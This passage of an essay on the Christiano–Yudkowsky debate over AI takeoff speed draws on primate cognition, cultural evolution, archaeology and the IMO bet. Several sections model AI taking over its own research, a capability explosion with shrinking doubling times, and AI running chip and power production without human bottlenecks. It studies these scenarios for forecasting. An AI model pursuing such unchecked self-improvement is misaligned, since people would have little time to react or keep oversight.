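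Herrmann and colleagues considered this strong support for the cultural hypothesis. The result is striking, but much of it comes from the demonstration task, which had only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Participants could also pass 90% of the physical tasks by guessing, compared with a third of the social ones, which tends to hide differences in ability. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them, so a tie at that age does not rule out a general advantage from the larger human brain later.

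The children also did better in one physical area, beating both kinds of apes on all three tasks that required them to judge causes without handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that the special human ability may be to understand hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts.

The tests may be too coarse to detect what extra neurons do. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons. The results were largely comparable to those of apes, though monkeys have far fewer cortical neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens also performed similarly to apes, which fits Christiano's remark that birds "are just smart." If these tests cannot distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees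 and toddlers on physical tasks is poor evidence against the importance of brain size.

### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Culture may itself have caused the growth in brain size. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues propose that brains in many species evolved to store and manage knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. They assume in their mathematical model that a larger brain is a burden in itself but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps an animal survive or have more offspring.

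Under certain conditions, the process reinforces itself. As a group accumulates knowledge, individuals that are better at learning and remembering it have more offspring. Their descendants have larger brains and add to the shared knowledge, which makes large brains even more valuable. Childhood also lengthens, giving the young more time to learn. Once the difficulty of giving birth limits head size, knowledge can keep growing as people specialize and set up schools.

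The conditions are narrow. Copying has to be accurate compared with what individuals can discover for themselves, and learners need access to several others who know different amounts, so that they can learn from whoever knows the most. A richer environment, where knowledge is more useful, also favors larger brains. This could explain why only one species took this path, even if intelligence would also have been useful to elephants or dinosaurs.

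It also partly answers Yudkowsky's point that the human way of life cannot explain how human intelligence began, because a small initial advantage is enough to start a loop of this kind. But Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that social learners still need some initial knowledge to copy, and that it has to come from somewhere. Their model also cannot show whether the change was a bigger brain or a better one, because it treats size, complexity and organization as a single quantity.

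Whether culture makes individuals cleverer is a separate question. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, notes the paradox that an animal that can copy others may have less need to think for itself. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, offer some evidence that copying others and thinking for oneself go together. They tested zoo orangutans and found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, find the cultural explanation of limited use, because a good theory should cover every species that has general intelligence and predict how to build machines that have it.

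Christiano credits both brain size and culture, and in 2021 he gave culture the smaller role. He did say that if a large planet of apes never reached space, he would blame "domesticity and cultural issues rather than intelligence," though he was not very confident about this. The loop between culture and brain growth is an inference that could be added to his view, since it would explain why brains grew so fast in the human line. He does not make the stronger claim that humans have hardly any advantage in general intelligence, which would contradict his emphasis on brain size.

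Recent work on chimpanzees suggests that cultural learning, too, grew out of something older. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to invent on their own. This ability is plausibly one requirement for cumulative culture, and finding it in chimpanzees is surprising given the apes' score of 10% on the demonstration task in 2007.

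Two papers from 2026 study wild chimpanzees. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* reports that they learn a broad range of skills by watching each other, not just the tool use that has attracted most research. An adult may eat several hundred kinds of food, many of which need their own technique. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* reports that chimpanzees in Senegal help spread tool use by passing each other tools and fruit. Both papers are about how skills spread, not how they improve over generations.

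If apes already have this much, the remaining difference may be small. Tennie and Over (2012), in *Cultural intelligence is key to explaining human tool use*, argue that a few key traits can explain modern human tool use, with social transmission central. Stout and Hecht (2017) trace human technology to hand-eye coordination and skillful object handling, which all primates share. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that a brain able to do science resembles one that controls a body very well, and it makes culture more compatible with his "more of the same" explanation than it first appears.

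## What a gradual handover to culture implies for AI

For most of the history of life, animals became more capable through genetic change. Humans now do so almost entirely through culture. Christiano thinks culture took over when it was about as fast as genetic evolution, and he expects AI to take over from human researchers in the same way.

### Taking over at equal speed

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this on September 14, 2021, Christiano asked why an AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, if people needed a year to do the same. He compared this to predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast from the moment it took over. An AI that improves steadily will match the speed of human researchers before exceeding it, so it should take the lead at about that point.

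A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how long a given AI would need to set off an explosion in capability without human help. Christiano guessed that this time falls smoothly, perhaps halving every year. All three agreed that an AI able to do it in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the slower one would arrive years earlier, while Yudkowsky doubted the gap had to be as long as two years.

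If the time does halve every year, waiting saves time at first. If an AI started today would need eight years, one started a year from now would need four and finish five years from today. Waiting another year stops helping once the AI needs only two years, so on these assumptions self-improvement would take over at about that point, long before any AI could do it in two hours.

Cotra thought the disagreement was about what happens earlier. A weak enough AI could never do the job alone, so the time it would need is infinite. As she understood them, Yudkowsky expected that time to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep shrinking.

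### Doublings that get shorter

In Christiano's illustration of the handover, AI output doubles every 12 months while humans do the research. Then AI takes over, and the next doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The doubling time first halves because AI at the crossover contributes as much as people do, so the two together work twice as fast as people alone.

The shrinking doublings add up to a limited time:

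6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

If output first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, 12 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months have passed after *n* doublings. After ten, output has grown 1,024-fold and about nine hours of the year remain. No physical process could continue like this to the end, since output would become infinite. But most of the growth would still come in the last few weeks, so a smooth handover can leave people very little time to react.

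This series assumes that AI can simply replace human researchers, but Christiano expected people and AI together to outpace AI alone. He said that if earlier AI had also had no effect on the physical economy, this would be the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, and he thought it fairly unlikely. He did not offer the series as his picture of a slow takeoff, and it would count as one only if world output had first doubled over a four-year period.

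The series also leaves out the approach to the crossover. Suppose that human research alone would double AI output every 12 months, and that AI's own contribution doubles whenever its output does. The doublings then shorten more gradually:

| AI's contribution compared with that of humans | Time for AI output to double |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 9.6 months |
| One half | 8 months |
| Equal | 6 months |
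| Twice | 4 months |
| Four times | 2.4 months |
| Eight times | 1.3 months |

In this version, progress speeds up noticeably before AI does half the work, and everything from the crossover onward takes about 15 months. That total depends heavily on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, the later doublings would take four years in total. At 90%, they would take nine. The crossover argument gives no reason to prefer one of these rates, because it only concerns how quickly AI takes over the work.

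### When human culture sped up

Christiano thought that culture began accelerating hundreds of thousands of years ago, well after brains did, and was almost at the finish line by tens of thousands of years ago.

The archaeological record is broadly consistent with this. Brains in the human line grew from about 450 cubic centimeters three million years ago to about 1,350 today. The oldest known stone tools, from Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, but tools changed very slowly for a long time. Handaxes appeared around 1.8 million years ago, and people were still making them to much the same design more than a million years later.

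Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, counted the steps needed to make tools of different ages. Toolmakers used no more than about seven steps before about 600,000 years ago, and as many as 18 afterward. In the last 100,000 years, people also engraved ochre, painted caves and crossed open sea, although brain size was no longer increasing. If there was a crossover, it probably fell between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago.

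Yudkowsky asked Christiano exactly when early humans' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Archaeologists cannot date this precisely, because brain volume and the number of steps in making a tool have no common unit. For AI, Christiano suggested tracking the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed investment. Nobody has a comparable measure for early humans. His claim that culture took over from evolution when the two were equally fast is therefore an inference from smooth change, and the dates only make it plausible.

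They also suggest that the handover was quick compared with what came before. Brain size took roughly two million years to double. If that corresponds to the 12-month doublings in Christiano's series, a crossover 600,000 years ago would be equivalent to one four months before the present, and a crossover 100,000 years ago to one less than three weeks before, whereas the series itself would allow a full year.

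Yudkowsky's deeper worry was hindsight. He said that an observer 20,000 years ago, reasoning as Christiano does, would have noted that humans could eat only what their surroundings offered and that their handaxes were unimpressive compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano thought it was already obvious by then that enormous change was only tens of thousands of years away. As Cotra put it, someone extrapolating the trend 100,000 years ago would have seen change speeding up and expected it to keep speeding up. Yudkowsky suspected that such a person would have chosen a less informative trend. This is a fair objection to using the dating as evidence that the change was predictable, since archaeologists study stone tools knowing what the toolmakers' descendants went on to do.

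### Chain reactions and farming

Christiano wrote that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a feedback process can change enormously at a threshold. He compared two nuclear reactions, one in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new neutrons and one in which it leads to 1.001. If both start with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has almost certainly died out and the second has about 22 million. He said humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, and likened this to a month of AI development.

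Christiano accepts that smooth processes can have thresholds, but a nuclear reactor shows measurable signs before it reaches one. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, a reactor below the threshold multiplies them by 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The multiplier is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team used the rising neutron count to predict when their reactor would sustain a chain reaction. If human research is the outside source, an AI just below the threshold should already be multiplying what people achieve.

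The length of that warning depends on how fast *k* rises. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Chicago reactor was nearly critical only an hour before it became critical. But at a *k* of 1.001, doubling takes about 700 generations. That is quick in a reactor, because neutron generations last a fraction of a second, but it would be very slow for AI if each generation required weeks of training. Crossing a threshold would produce an explosion in AI only if *k* rose well above one or the cycles of improvement became very short.

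Yudkowsky also thought that a critical last part of the human jump came when people began to expand their own food supply instead of depending on what the savanna provided. Farming let a larger population clear more land, which fed a still larger population. The equivalent for AI would be making its own chips and power plants. He said that running whole cycles of chip manufacturing on AI labor, without human bottlenecks, would matter more to an explosion than the things he usually had in mind.

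Farming developed so gradually that each generation would have noticed little change. People near the Sea of Galilee were gathering and grinding wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, and farming became established more than ten thousand years later. The same change was sudden for other large animals, which had to adapt genetically. Humans could be in a similar position if AI develops much faster than laws and institutions can change.

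### Have AI systems already made this jump?

If culture made humans powerful, AI may not make a similar jump, because AI systems already learn from what humans have written. Matthew Barnett made a version of this argument in 2019. He distinguished between inventing things from scratch and absorbing what others know. If humans dominate because they can invent, a key change in brain design may have given them that ability, and a similar change could do the same for AI. But if humans dominate because they can absorb culture, AI already had the key ability in a weak form. OpenAI's GPT-2 could absorb culture, though badly, and Barnett saw no further sharp boundary between doing it badly and doing it well.

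*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, a 2022 post, adds that chimpanzees faced an obstacle that AI does not. They had almost no accumulated knowledge to learn from, so they were under little pressure to get better at learning it, and without better learners the knowledge could not accumulate. Language models have had a huge stock of human writing to learn from since their first training run, and that stock will stay roughly the same size until AI adds a lot to it.

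Neither argument rules out a jump in how well AI uses what it reads. A single new algorithm might let a system build a deep understanding from the same texts that gave an earlier system only superficial knowledge.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated how much learning animals lose when each generation has to start again. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives through culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Each leading model uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing all the computation from earlier models would help only modestly. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would add 11%.

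Pope's figure of 100,000 describes a stage after the handover, so it is consistent with Christiano's claim that culture took over when it was as fast as genetic evolution. On Pope's assumptions, culture matches the speed of genetic evolution when about one billionth of what people learn survives. How abrupt the handover was depends on how fast that share rose, and the stone tools suggest the rise took hundreds of thousands of years.

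A weakness in Pope's account is that genes were never animals' only way to pass on information. Chimpanzees learn a broad range of skills by watching each other, so skills could outlive the animal that learned them long before humans existed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like an early language. Human ancestors may have needed some further discovery to start accumulating culture, and we do not know whether AI still lacks an equivalent. GPT-4, for example, could not carry what a user taught it in one conversation into the next.

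Pope thinks fast takeoff remains possible. AI could contribute to AI research, and progress would accelerate sharply once AI contributed more than people do, which is essentially Christiano's crossover. AI could also gather its own training data. Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

AI may still gain more from culture than humans did. People spend years teaching each other a skill and copy it imperfectly, whereas a developer can copy a trained model exactly and run thousands of copies at once. Combining what different copies learn is harder. If AI systems get good at that, their shared knowledge could grow much faster than human culture, even if their first exposure to culture caused no jump.

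In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a jump for another reason. He thinks today's large language models will never become superintelligent and that researchers have not yet discovered a fairly simple core of intelligence. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that could learn computing and rocketry without modification. He guesses that training an AI built on this core might take only one gaming graphics card.

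Byrnes also estimates that going from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He compares this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development. He thinks takeoff would be very sharp even if the AI did nothing to improve itself. He also thinks a new kind of AI would look irrelevant until it was almost finished, because language models can already do so much.

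The way evolution works is some evidence against his view. Natural selection usually keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so the parts of the brain's algorithm were probably useful before the whole algorithm was complete. Researchers could presumably also use a partial version, perhaps combined with a language model in a large data center. But researchers who copy the parts in the wrong order may get nothing useful until they add the last one.

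Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found the core yet, given the money at stake. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He expects language models to help in the search only in the way earlier research tools have.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky made checkable forecasts on one question, whether an AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, by the end of 2025. Developers had to build the AI before the contest. Christiano recorded the forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* gives the odds as under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky.

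In July 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had reached gold-medal level under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced a similar result. Yudkowsky had therefore forecast better than Christiano. If Christiano's probability of a gold medal was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, the result favors Yudkowsky by two to one. Failure would have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because both thought failure likely.

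The result is much weaker evidence about jumps in AI ability. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, Google's specialized system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Google's and OpenAI's new models solved the same five, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. AI thus won gold earlier than Christiano expected, but without a clear jump in ability. He had said in advance that he would take such a result mainly as evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

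### Telling the two views apart

Progress in computer Go looks more like evidence for sudden change, and Christiano and colleagues discussed it in September 2021. By Christiano's estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo stood about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he put it about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

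Christiano still expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He attributed the jump in Go to a change from lone programmers to a large laboratory, and expected quick gains wherever few people had worked before. The Go result would support Yudkowsky's view more strongly if a similar jump appeared in something developers had long been trying to improve, such as the speed of AI research.

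Counting the tasks AI can do makes it easy to overestimate how much AI speeds up research. If AI instantly did 40% of all research work, people would still have to do the other 60%, so research would go at most 1.67 times as fast. AI would have to take over at least half the work to double the speed of research, which is the speedup at Christiano's crossover.

Christiano predicted in 2021 that poor coding assistants would gradually improve and speed up programming well before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation in such tools or a massive leap, so their steady improvement would be only modest evidence against his view.

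A steady rate of AI progress would not show which view is right either, because Christiano's series begins with equal doublings and Yudkowsky expects little acceleration until AI crosses a threshold. If Christiano is right, progress should start to accelerate while people still do a large share of the research, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it could stay steady until the research hardly needs them.
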